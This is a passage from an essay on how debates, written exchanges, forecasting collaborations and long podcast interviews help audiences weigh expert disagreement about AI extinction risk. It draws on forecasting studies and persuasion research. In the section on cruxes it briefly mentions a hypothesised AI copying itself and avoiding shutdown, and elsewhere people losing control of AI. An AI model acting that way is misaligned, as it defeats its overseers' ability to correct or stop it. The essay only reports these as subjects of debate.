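Wilf also objected to how Miller used his figure of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a market outbreak if the virus had leaked. By definition, a likelihood ratio compares that chance with the chance of a market outbreak if the virus had come from animals. Wilf put the second chance below 3%, which would cut the ratio from 10,000 to less than 300.

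The judges' account weakens the complaint. Both said they relied mainly on ordinary reasoning and used the calculations as a supplement. One doubted that a calculation was an appropriate way to decide, and had included his only because that seemed fair after he had criticized Rootclaim's. Alexander accepted Wilf's principle but warned against overdoing it. For example, anyone can list 100 ways in which the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, and allowing 1% for each leaves only a 37% chance of a sunrise.

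Miller also showed a slide on which he multiplied about twenty factors to get odds of roughly 1 in 5 × 10²⁵. This assumes the factors are independent, but scientists who make one odd choice may well make another. Alexander at first described the slide as partly a joke at Rootclaim's expense. Because readers had been holding it against Miller, Alexander later apologized and said it was entirely a joke.

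Six people who took part in the debate or followed it closely, including both debaters and both judges, worked out their own odds, which spanned 23 orders of magnitude. After fifteen hours of shared evidence, the four who were not debaters had come to the same side of the question, but their odds still differed by a factor of about 50. This gives little reason to hope that a longer debate would settle whether the chance of extinction from AI is 1% or 20%.

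Long formats also reward preparation. Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world. This is better evidence of expertise than a confident manner, since few people could fake that knowledge for 15 hours, but a listener still has to infer that Miller is right because he knows more. Wilf has since said he would prefer to debate in text, where memory and quick thinking matter less, and to hear from the judges along the way so he can correct misunderstandings. Alexander liked both ideas but doubted they would have changed the result.

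Agreeing on judges can be a bigger obstacle than finding the time. Wilf had accepted a similar challenge from Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, and a year later they were still arguing about who should judge. On AI risk, people who know enough to follow the argument have often already taken sides. The format would work better for a dispute about a past event, such as how an AI agent broke into an outside system, than for a forecast, because the judges would have records to examine.

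### Arguing in writing

People who disagreed about AI had tried written exchanges long before Wilf proposed one. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, argued for weeks on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that an AI system able to improve itself might rapidly outstrip the rest of the world. Hanson expected more gradual progress, spread across many systems and companies. Each could quote the other exactly and take days to reply. They didn't reach agreement, and few lay judges will read the collected exchange, which runs to hundreds of pages.

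Summaries make such exchanges easier to follow. In 2021 Yudkowsky and another researcher, Richard Ngo, discussed how hard AI alignment is in a text chat that Yudkowsky's colleague Soares moderated. The published transcripts include running summaries by Ngo and by Soares, so readers can compare how each camp understood the conversation. A point that appears in only one summary is a good place to look for a misunderstanding.

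Moving a debate into writing doesn't make opponents friendlier. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined, saying that live debates are confrontational and not a way to seek the truth, and published an open letter with his reasons for thinking AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed about live debates but said he had wanted a confrontation because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Pinker's letter still gave the public his arguments in a form that Alexander could answer one by one.

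### Finding the disagreement first

In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Resolution, for 90 minutes at an AI alignment conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they suspected the other didn't share, and the listener held his hand higher the more strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said that current human institutions probably can't control AI systems much smarter than people, and Irving signaled strong disagreement. They then chose to examine in depth how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

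This takes little time and would have helped in Toronto. A show of hands before the vote would have revealed that Yann LeCun and his teammate Melanie Mitchell disagreed about whether superhuman AI was coming. But the method is crude, because two people can hold their hands at the same height and mean different things. It also doesn't work for people who are only listening, and gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, had to add the gestures in brackets for readers.

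Liron Shapira, who hosts the online series Doom Debates and thinks AI will probably cause human extinction, divides the question into separate claims before debating it. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity* (Shapira, 2026), he defended three claims at a conference in June: superintelligent AI is coming soon, people won't align the first such systems, and the outcome will be lethal even if they do. Challengers took on one claim at a time, and the audience voted on when to bring in the next challenger.

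Because Shapira separates the claims, a listener can see how much depends on each. Suppose she gives the first a probability of 80%, the second 70% and the third 50%, and assumes that failing to align the systems is always fatal. Her probability of extinction is

0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.68

If a challenger then persuades her that the chance of failing to align the first systems is only 20%, the result falls to 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.48. Because of the third claim, a challenger can win the argument about alignment and still leave her close to even odds of extinction. The audience may vote to move on because they are convinced or bored, so the vote doesn't show whether a claim survived the challenge.

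Asking opponents for numbers makes their remaining disagreement clearer. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says he expected a debate but found they agreed on much more than he had thought. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. If it happens, the result will favor Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by at least 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favor Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1. The two are much closer than Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan were.

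Erdil traced most of the gap between his view and Kokotajlo's to a single question, which a listener trying to choose between them can now read about. The question is how much faster progress would be if AI systems took over AI research but got no more computing power. They might use their existing computing power so much more efficiently that ten years of progress takes six months, or the gains might soon run out. Kokotajlo thinks the faster outcome is more likely than not, while Erdil puts it at 10% to 20% over the next three years.

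Kokotajlo also corrected his host, Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo said he didn't think we would probably all be dead by then, but that people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially. Viewers who heard only the introduction would have judged him on a claim he doesn't make.

### Eight weeks between skeptics and the concerned

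The Forecasting Research Institute has tested what happens when people argue about AI risk for much longer, beginning in 2022 with a tournament on threats to humanity. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and were rewarded for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Their views barely converged. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki.

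The institute followed this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project in which opponents try to agree on what would test their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

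For eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
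| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate was initially 250 times the skeptics' and later about 170 times. The arguments may have contributed little even to that small change, because many participants said they updated for reasons other than the arguments.

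Although the two groups still disagreed, each could summarize the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. They took this, along with the hours participants had put in, as moderate evidence against the idea that the dispute persists because the two sides aren't listening. But a reader of the summary they posted online noticed at least one gap. The skeptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its opening claim, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, go further and argue that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. They were comparing their own view, that AI will change society gradually like earlier technologies, with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo helped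 write.

A lay judge may gain more from understanding where experts disagree than from seeing them converge. If the two groups had converged on 5%, an outsider couldn't have told whether they were persuaded by good arguments or just wanted to get along. Instead, an outsider can learn that both groups expect powerful AI this century and even have similar fears about the next thousand years. They disagree about how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Asking a podcast guest about these disagreements would be more useful than asking how worried they are.

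Some of the disagreement comes from general habits of thought, which more hours of debate about AI may do little to change. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, to which the concerned group gave more weight.

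### What a crux can settle

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to find cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their estimates, usually ones that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics would take a demonstration much more seriously than a theory, and the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one.

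On average, one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair.

| | Chance the abilities are found | Catastrophe, if found | Catastrophe, if not found | Catastrophe, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Skeptic | 40% | 0.175% | 0.05% | 0.10% |

Each person's current estimate must equal the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. The concerned participant's current estimate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 17.5% = 25%. Someone who expected to end up at a different number on average should already have moved to it.

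The gap is now 24.9 points. It would grow to 29.8 if testers found the abilities and shrink to about 17.5 if they didn't. An observer who considers both outcomes equally likely would expect a gap of 23.6, about 5% smaller than it is now. If the two people had agreed on how likely the discovery was, the expected gap at that probability would be the same as the current one. So a crux can bring people closer on average only if they also disagree about how likely each outcome is.

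The example also shows that whether disagreement shrinks depends on how one measures it. If testers find the abilities, the skeptic's estimate rises by three-quarters and the concerned participant's by only a fifth, yet the gap in percentage points widens because the skeptic's estimate is so small. The ratio between the estimates narrows from 250:1 to about 170:1. A report that both sides became more worried but moved further apart could therefore be accurate even if the skeptic had learned a great deal.

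The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Some favorite topics of public debate, such as the near-term effect of AI on the economy, were weak cruxes. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views is reasonable if the peers have examined the evidence separately, but if they are all watching one another, a whole group can keep or change its view with little new evidence.

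### How the forecasts have scored

Some of the predictions are old enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers, including some on energy and weapons as well as AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki reports that experts gave the advances that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

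Later forecasts show a similar pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

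Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The survey's forecast for AI's results on a hacking test was 20 points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

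Another reader replied to Rosenberg and colleagues that if a long, complicated case for AI risk fails to persuade smart people with excellent forecasting records, that is a strong sign the case isn't good enough. This argument would be more convincing if their records on AI were as good. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, and they have predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts they disagreed with. But the experts' better forecasts of the speed of progress don't show that they are right about its consequences.

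A rough calculation suggests how much the scores should change the estimate of someone who initially trusted both groups equally. Averaging the concerned group's final estimate of 20% and the skeptics' 0.12% gives her about a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100. For the AI advances that occurred, the tournament's experts had given probabilities about two and a half times as high as the superforecasters had. If she now trusts the concerned group two and a half times as much as the skeptics, her estimate rises to about 14%. Even this change is probably too large, because both groups already expected powerful AI this century and the short-term questions explained little of their disagreement. Neither group has a record that can be scored on whether an advanced system would develop dangerous goals or whether people could stop it.

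## Long interviews: what they reveal and what they leave untested

Few people will follow opponents through weeks of written argument or fifteen hours of debate, but many more will listen to an AI researcher or executive talk to a friendly host for two or three hours. Such an interview can show a speaker's reasoning in more detail than a stage debate can, but usually nobody present has much reason to look for mistakes in it.

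### What the extra time allows

When Yann LeCun told a reporter that he was not worried "at all" about extinction, readers had little reasoning to examine. He had said far more in his interview on episode 416 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) identifies fifteen stated premises behind his conclusion that people can manage AI's catastrophic risks, and a listener can accept some and doubt others. He said that superintelligence will arrive gradually, so engineers can add safeguards along the way. He also said that people could use well-behaved AI systems against rogue ones, and that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

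A long answer can also include qualifications that a single figure leaves out. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* records Google's chief executive saying in June 2025 that he was optimistic about doom scenarios because he had faith that humanity would rise to meet the danger. He also seems to call the underlying risk "actually pretty high", though the transcript garbles the sentence. Suppose someone with this view put the risk at 20% if people did little, and expected people's efforts to remove nine-tenths of it. Asked for a number, that person would say 2%. A listener who heard the full answer and agreed about the danger, but expected governments to delay, would arrive at a much higher figure and know which step to dispute.

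An interview doesn't end in a vote, so a guest loses less by admitting doubt or thinking aloud. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says he shows colleagues how he reached a conclusion so that they "can disagree with your reasoning steps" and not only with the outcome. At Nvidia, he has about sixty senior staff to challenge his reasoning, almost all with a background in engineering, but on a podcast the host has to do it.

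Recordings also let people hold speakers to what they said. Huang told Fridman in March 2026 that AI had already reached AGI. When he declared it again in September, Fortune (2026) could count two earlier declarations and look up how Nvidia's stock had moved after the last one. (It fell 0.3%.)

### What a guest can avoid

Guests choose whether to appear, so an appearance can itself be evidence of a strong case. Suppose speakers with a strong case accept 60% of invitations from a demanding host, and speakers with a weak case accept 20%. Appearing on that host's show would then be 3:1 evidence of a strong case. If both groups accept 90% of a gentler host's invitations, appearing on the gentler show is no evidence at all. Listeners seldom learn who declined, so they can't easily use acceptance rates to tell the two kinds of host apart.

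A host who embarrasses one chief executive may also not get another as a guest, since chief executives talk to each other. Even a host who doesn't worry about this has to choose which claims to contest, because contesting everything would use up a two-hour interview and leave the listener with no clear account of what the guest thinks. The guest can also steer toward familiar topics and repeat answers that have worked before.

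A host rarely has both the knowledge and the motive to object that a rival expert would have. In the lone-advocate experiments, judges who questioned the expert still often failed to draw out the evidence against a wrong answer. Podcast listeners can't ask questions, and regular listeners who trust the host may assume that there are no objections if the host doesn't raise any.

### One guest, two hosts

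Huang gave two long interviews about three weeks apart in the spring of 2026. The hosts mostly chose different topics, so comparing the interviews isn't an experiment, but his interests were the same in both.

Fridman, who interviewed Huang on March 23, was deferential. He introduced Nvidia as "one of the most important and influential companies" in the history of civilization, and ended by saying that "as a fan" he couldn't wait to see what Huang did next. In between, he asked how long it would take AI to do Huang's job, which he defined as starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

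Fridman asked whether an AI system could run a billion-dollar company. Huang said it was "possible", because Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. He said an AI agent might make a little app that a few billion people used for 50 cents before it went out of business. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

Huang's answer to one mild follow-up showed how little his claim that AGI had been achieved meant. He thought AI might have a brief hit with an app but had no chance of doing what he had done at Nvidia. Fridman didn't point out how much this weakened the claim. He remarked that it would get a lot of people excited, and they moved on to programming. The declaration made headlines. A week later Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported that recent research papers had concluded AGI had not arrived and had proposed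 new ways to measure it. In September Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare it. An opponent could have raised both the research and the possible incentive during the interview.

Fridman also asked Huang about China, but only about how the country had built so many successful technology companies. In nearly two and a half hours, neither man mentioned US limits on selling AI chips to China, which matter a great deal to Nvidia's business.

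Limits on chip sales took up 37 minutes of the Dwarkesh Podcast on April 15. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, said he didn't know whether selling the chips was a good idea, but that he liked to "play devil's advocate" against his guests. He had argued against the limits with Dario Amodei, who supports them.

Patel's argument started from Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. He said American companies had built such a model first because they had more computing power, which gave them time to repair their software before anyone else had one. He argued that selling chips to China would shorten that time and let China run more copies of such a model, and that a million AI hackers would be more dangerous than a thousand.

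Huang replied that China already had enough computing power, because it has plenty of energy and can link large numbers of older chips. He said that if Nvidia stayed out, AI developers would learn to build on Chinese chips, and those chips might then spread around the world.

Huang had said that Nvidia could beat its Chinese rival Huawei because its chips were better, and also that China would do just as well without them. When Patel asked how both could be true, Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese companies would buy from Huawei, but it also suggests that they would be better off with Nvidia's chips, which was Patel's point. Huang then said the chips were better because they were easier to program.

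Patel finally asked Huang to set the benefits aside and say whether the hacking danger was a potential downside of selling. Huang instead talked about the cost of giving up the world's second-largest market. A listener who knew nothing about chips could tell that he hadn't answered. Earlier, he had agreed that it would be "not good" if a Chinese company got such a model first and found the flaws in American software. A cross-examiner would have read that earlier answer back to him and asked the question again.

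The technical disputes were harder to follow. Patel said that Chinese chips had much slower memory, though he didn't know the numbers offhand, and that China lacked the machines to make the most advanced chips. "Not at all true," Huang said. Asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, he said "millions". A rival chip designer might have known whether he was right, but Patel could only move to the next point, and a lay listener had to guess who was better informed. Two weeks later the economics writer Noah Smith set out to check the claims in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (Smith, 2026). He sided with Patel on one central point, that the export limits are holding back Chinese AI.

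Patel was playing devil's advocate, and John Stuart Mill would have preferred an opponent who believed the argument. But unlike most opponents, Patel would lose nothing if Huang turned out to be right, so he could spend the time looking for the crux, a word he used several times. Huang thought the crux was that Patel argued from extremes. Patel said his argument needed only that each additional chip helps a little.

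Fridman and Patel both left some of Huang's claims untested. Huang told Fridman that predictions of AI replacing radiologists had done harm by scaring people away from the profession, and he used the example again with Patel. Neither host asked for evidence, although Huang had also told Fridman that the number of radiologists had grown. Huang also predicted to Patel that in a few years the United States would regret giving up the Chinese market, and invited him to have the same conversation again when it did. Neither man named a year or a market share that would show the prediction was wrong, so Huang may never have to admit it if it fails.

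The Patel interview also shows why executives might prefer the other kind of interview. Two days after its release, Kantrowitz (2026) wrote in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* that Huang's answers on competition and China "fell flat" when Patel pressed him. Huang didn't seem to mind, though. When Patel offered to change the subject, Huang said, "You don't have to move on. I'm enjoying it."

### What guests leave unsaid

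Two interviews can't show what usually happens. Koçak and colleagues looked at Fridman's interviews from the first episode in April 2018 to episode 493 in March 2026, except two that were unavailable. They used AI models to find what each guest concluded about the risks and effects of AI, and why.

The models first divided each transcript into segments of 10 to 20 minutes and summarized what the guest said about AI, leaving out Fridman's remarks. They then listed each conclusion and the premises behind it, and sorted the premises into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, causes and effects, values, and definitions. If an argument needed a step that the guest hadn't mentioned, the models added it and marked it as unstated. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

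This produced 1,943 conclusions. Guests typically supported a conclusion with about five premises, and 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one *unstated premise*, a step the argument needs but the speaker never says.

Some unstated premises are harmless. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, said that doing so would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. He didn't add that nobody has ever managed this with complex software, but that premise hardly needed stating. The investor Marc Andreessen left out a more important one when he said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He did not say why the claim that AI could destroy humanity counts as extraordinary. People who expect machines to become far more capable than humans may find it ordinary, and a host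 could have asked him about it.

The models next compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including those of guests who had never met. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true. The models identified the premises on which each pair conflicted and picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled the others. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, conflicted on seven points, but four of these followed from their disagreement over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up.

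| Type of premise | How often guests left it unstated, all AI topics | Share of premises, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current or past facts | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecasts | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Causes and effects | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Values | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 39.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Using only old recordings, Koçak and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts. Facts made up the largest share of the premises but less than a fifth of the root disagreements. This fits what the Forecasting Research Institute found when it had skeptics and worried experts argue for eight weeks.

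The table suggests that "What would make that happen?" is a better question for a host to ask than another request for a date or a percentage. Guests nearly always say their forecasts aloud, so listeners can notice them. But they leave unstated about a third of their claims about cause and effect, the type on which opposing guests most often disagree.

Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists on the show may have felt they had to argue more fully. A longer argument isn't necessarily better. If an argument needs all its premises, and each is independently 90% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 59% with five premises and 53% with six.

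The analysis doesn't test whether any premise is true, and its labels can make this easy to miss. LeCun said that a different kind of AI system can have built-in rules such as "obey humans", and the analysis labels this a fact because he put it in the present tense. But he had admitted in 2023 that nobody had built his design for safe AI. The low share of factual disagreement therefore doesn't show that the guests had their facts right.

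Koçak and colleagues chose the podcast partly because, in their view, Fridman, the host, "consistently probes" his guests' technical beliefs and values. But they removed his questions before using models to identify premises, so their results also can't show whether he drew out a hidden step in a guest's argument or left it unquestioned. The Huang interview has an example of each.

Two doctoral students checked a sample of the output and accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation. But they compared the arguments with the summaries, so they wouldn't have caught anything the summaries left out. The 76% figure also has no baseline. People leave out obvious steps in most conversations, and we won't know whether podcast guests leave out more than other speakers until someone analyzes debates or court testimony in the same way.

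### An audience before and after

The Harvard survey in March 2026 measured opinion before and after an event with a sympathetic but questioning host, Greg Kestin. Nate Soares talked for 13 minutes, then answered questions from Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin had gathered counterarguments from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether chatbots might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values better.

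Kestin and Soares found that the average risk estimate among the 89 people who answered both times rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose 20 points, mostly because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so it could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
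|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The groups started with similar risk estimates, but by the end, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher ones. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the one about chatbots. That is possible, but only two experts changed their answers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The experts may also have already known the arguments.

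Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among newcomers. The share of people who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who heard a lone advocate became more confident without becoming more accurate.

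The survey has other weaknesses besides its self-selected audience and lack of a comparison group, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. About half of the roughly 180 people who came are missing from the matched results, and some of the rest may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, the host, were also the two researchers. If a second audience had heard Soares without the counterarguments, and a third had heard him face an opponent, the survey could have shown what Kestin's questions added.

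### Why answering an objection persuades

Research on persuasion suggests that a host who raises objections can make the guest more persuasive.

The research began in the US Army near the end of the Second World War. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested two radio talks that told soldiers to expect a long war with Japan. One talk gave only arguments for this view, and the other also brought up arguments against it. Both were meant to move opinion in the same direction, according to the researchers' summary for the US Social Science Research Council (SSRC). *The Communication*, a textbook chapter, reports that the experiment had two groups of 214 soldiers and a comparison group of 197.

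Overall, the two talks were about equally persuasive. The one-sided talk worked better on soldiers who already expected a long war, and the two-sided talk worked better on those who didn't. Both talks said the war with Japan would probably last at least two years after Germany's defeat. Japan surrendered about three months after Germany did, so a more persuasive talk misled the soldiers more.

Daniel O'Keefe later combined the results of 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection and refuted it were more credible and more persuasive than messages that left it out. Messages that mentioned an objection without refuting it were less persuasive than messages that left it out, and no more credible.

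A host who raises an objection could help or hurt the speaker. Suppose that 40% of listeners would think of the objection themselves, and that it puts off anyone who has it in mind and hears no satisfactory answer. If neither the host nor the speaker mentions it, the speaker keeps the other 60%. If the host raises it, all the listeners have it in mind, so the speaker keeps only those satisfied by the answer, and loses everyone by not answering. Raising the objection therefore helps a speaker whose answer satisfies more than 60% of listeners and hurts one whose answer satisfies fewer.

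The answer doesn't have to be correct for this calculation to hold. A lay judge often can't tell whether it is, and may notice only that the guest had an answer ready. In the invented figures below, an answer defending a sound claim satisfies 80% of listeners, and one defending an unsound claim satisfies 70%.

| | Believe the sound claim | Believe the unsound claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody raises the objection | 60% | 60% | 0 |
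| The host raises it and the guest answers | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| An opponent then replies to the answer | 75% | 40% | 35 |

The host's question makes listeners slightly better at telling the two claims apart, but it mainly makes both more believable, which is the reverse of the skepticism effect. An opponent's reply would help much more if listeners could recognize a good reply, as they often could when debaters had verified quotations to show them.

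The effect may be small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or present one side or two. The typical difference was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 55 people persuaded in 100 instead of 45. Results also varied so much that the option that works better on average could easily do worse the next time. So we can't tell whether Kestin's counterarguments made Soares more or less persuasive at Harvard.

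Listeners can still check whether the host follows up on the guest's answers. Patel returned to the same objection many times, so his audience heard him test several of Huang's answers. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues inside and outside universities, but those colleagues were not on stage to say whether Soares had answered them.

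## What audiences go by when they judge a speaker

A listener who can't check an expert's argument still forms an opinion of the expert. She may base it on how confident and fluent the expert sounds, what titles they hold, how they treat an opponent, and whether she already liked or agreed with them. These cues are present in every format, but the formats differ in what other information she can use.

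Psychologists usually study a cue such as confidence by having a confident speaker and a hesitant one say the same thing and seeing which one people believe. This shows whether people use the cue, but not whether they are wrong to use it, because the experiment makes confidence unrelated to who is right. Outside the laboratory, confidence might be evidence that a speaker is right. If experts sound sure 70% of the time when they are right and 50% of the time when they are wrong, a confident answer favors the claim by 1.4 to 1. If media training makes them sound sure 95% of the time whether they are right or wrong, a confident answer is no evidence for the claim.

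### Confidence, and who checks it

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments in which students found a sure witness more credible than an uncertain one when neither had been shown to make an error, but less credible when both had. Forty-eight students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a theft on a campus. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain, and in half the versions the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief left. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) reports that an uncertain witness who made the mistake was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a sure witness who made none.

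In a second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They preferred the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that whom people believed depended on calibration, here meaning whether a witness had been sure only when right. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the results.

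All of these experiments measured credibility. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, also tested whether people followed the advisers who were right. In their second experiment, 377 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs and could revise each guess after seeing a fictional adviser's estimate. The researchers separately varied whether the adviser was right and whether the adviser claimed to be about 95% or about 30% sure. Some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some could give up a lottery ticket to find out, and the rest never found out. The table shows how far participants moved from their own estimate toward the adviser's.

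| Did participants learn whether the adviser was right? | Adviser right | Adviser wrong | Adviser confident | Adviser unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, free | 82% | 53% | 72% | 63% |
| Only if they paid | No clear difference | No clear difference | 77% | 54% |
| No | 77% | 79% | 93% | 60% |

When feedback was free, participants followed the accurate advisers, and the remaining effect of confidence could be due to chance. Without feedback, they followed the confident advisers and couldn't tell at all which ones were accurate. An interview in which nobody challenges the speaker is like the condition without feedback.

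Many interviews are closer to the middle row, because a listener could look up a guest's past claims but it would take an evening. In that condition, 53% of participants with an unsure adviser paid for feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Participants therefore checked confident advisers less often, even though those advisers' errors would have done more damage. A prepared opponent helps by doing the checking for the audience. But participants who paid learned whether the adviser was right as soon as they had given their final estimate, and nobody can give listeners that feedback on a forecast about AI in 2040. An opponent can only show how the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out.

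Listeners can also make too much of an error. Suppose that in an ordinary interview, a well-calibrated expert confidently says something false 10% of the time and an overconfident one does so 40% of the time. Such an error is then four times as likely from an overconfident expert. But if an opponent has searched two hundred hours of recordings, he might find an error by 90% of well-calibrated experts and 98% of overconfident ones. The ratio is then only about 1.1 to 1, though the error sounds just as bad when he reads it out. So a listener should ask how hard the opponent had to look and whether the error bears on the main claim. The theft witness's mistake about the time did, but Elon Musk's unfamiliarity with the nickname "safety card" had little to do with whether AI is dangerous.

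### Confidence without a claim

A speaker can seem sure without saying so. In the first experiment in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose a partner for a quiz with a cash prize. Half read statements in which one candidate said he had beaten the vast majority of people on a practice round and the other said he had probably scored below average. The other half watched short videos in which neither man mentioned the practice round. One man spread his arms over the neighboring chairs and spoke firmly, while the other hunched forward and spoke softly.

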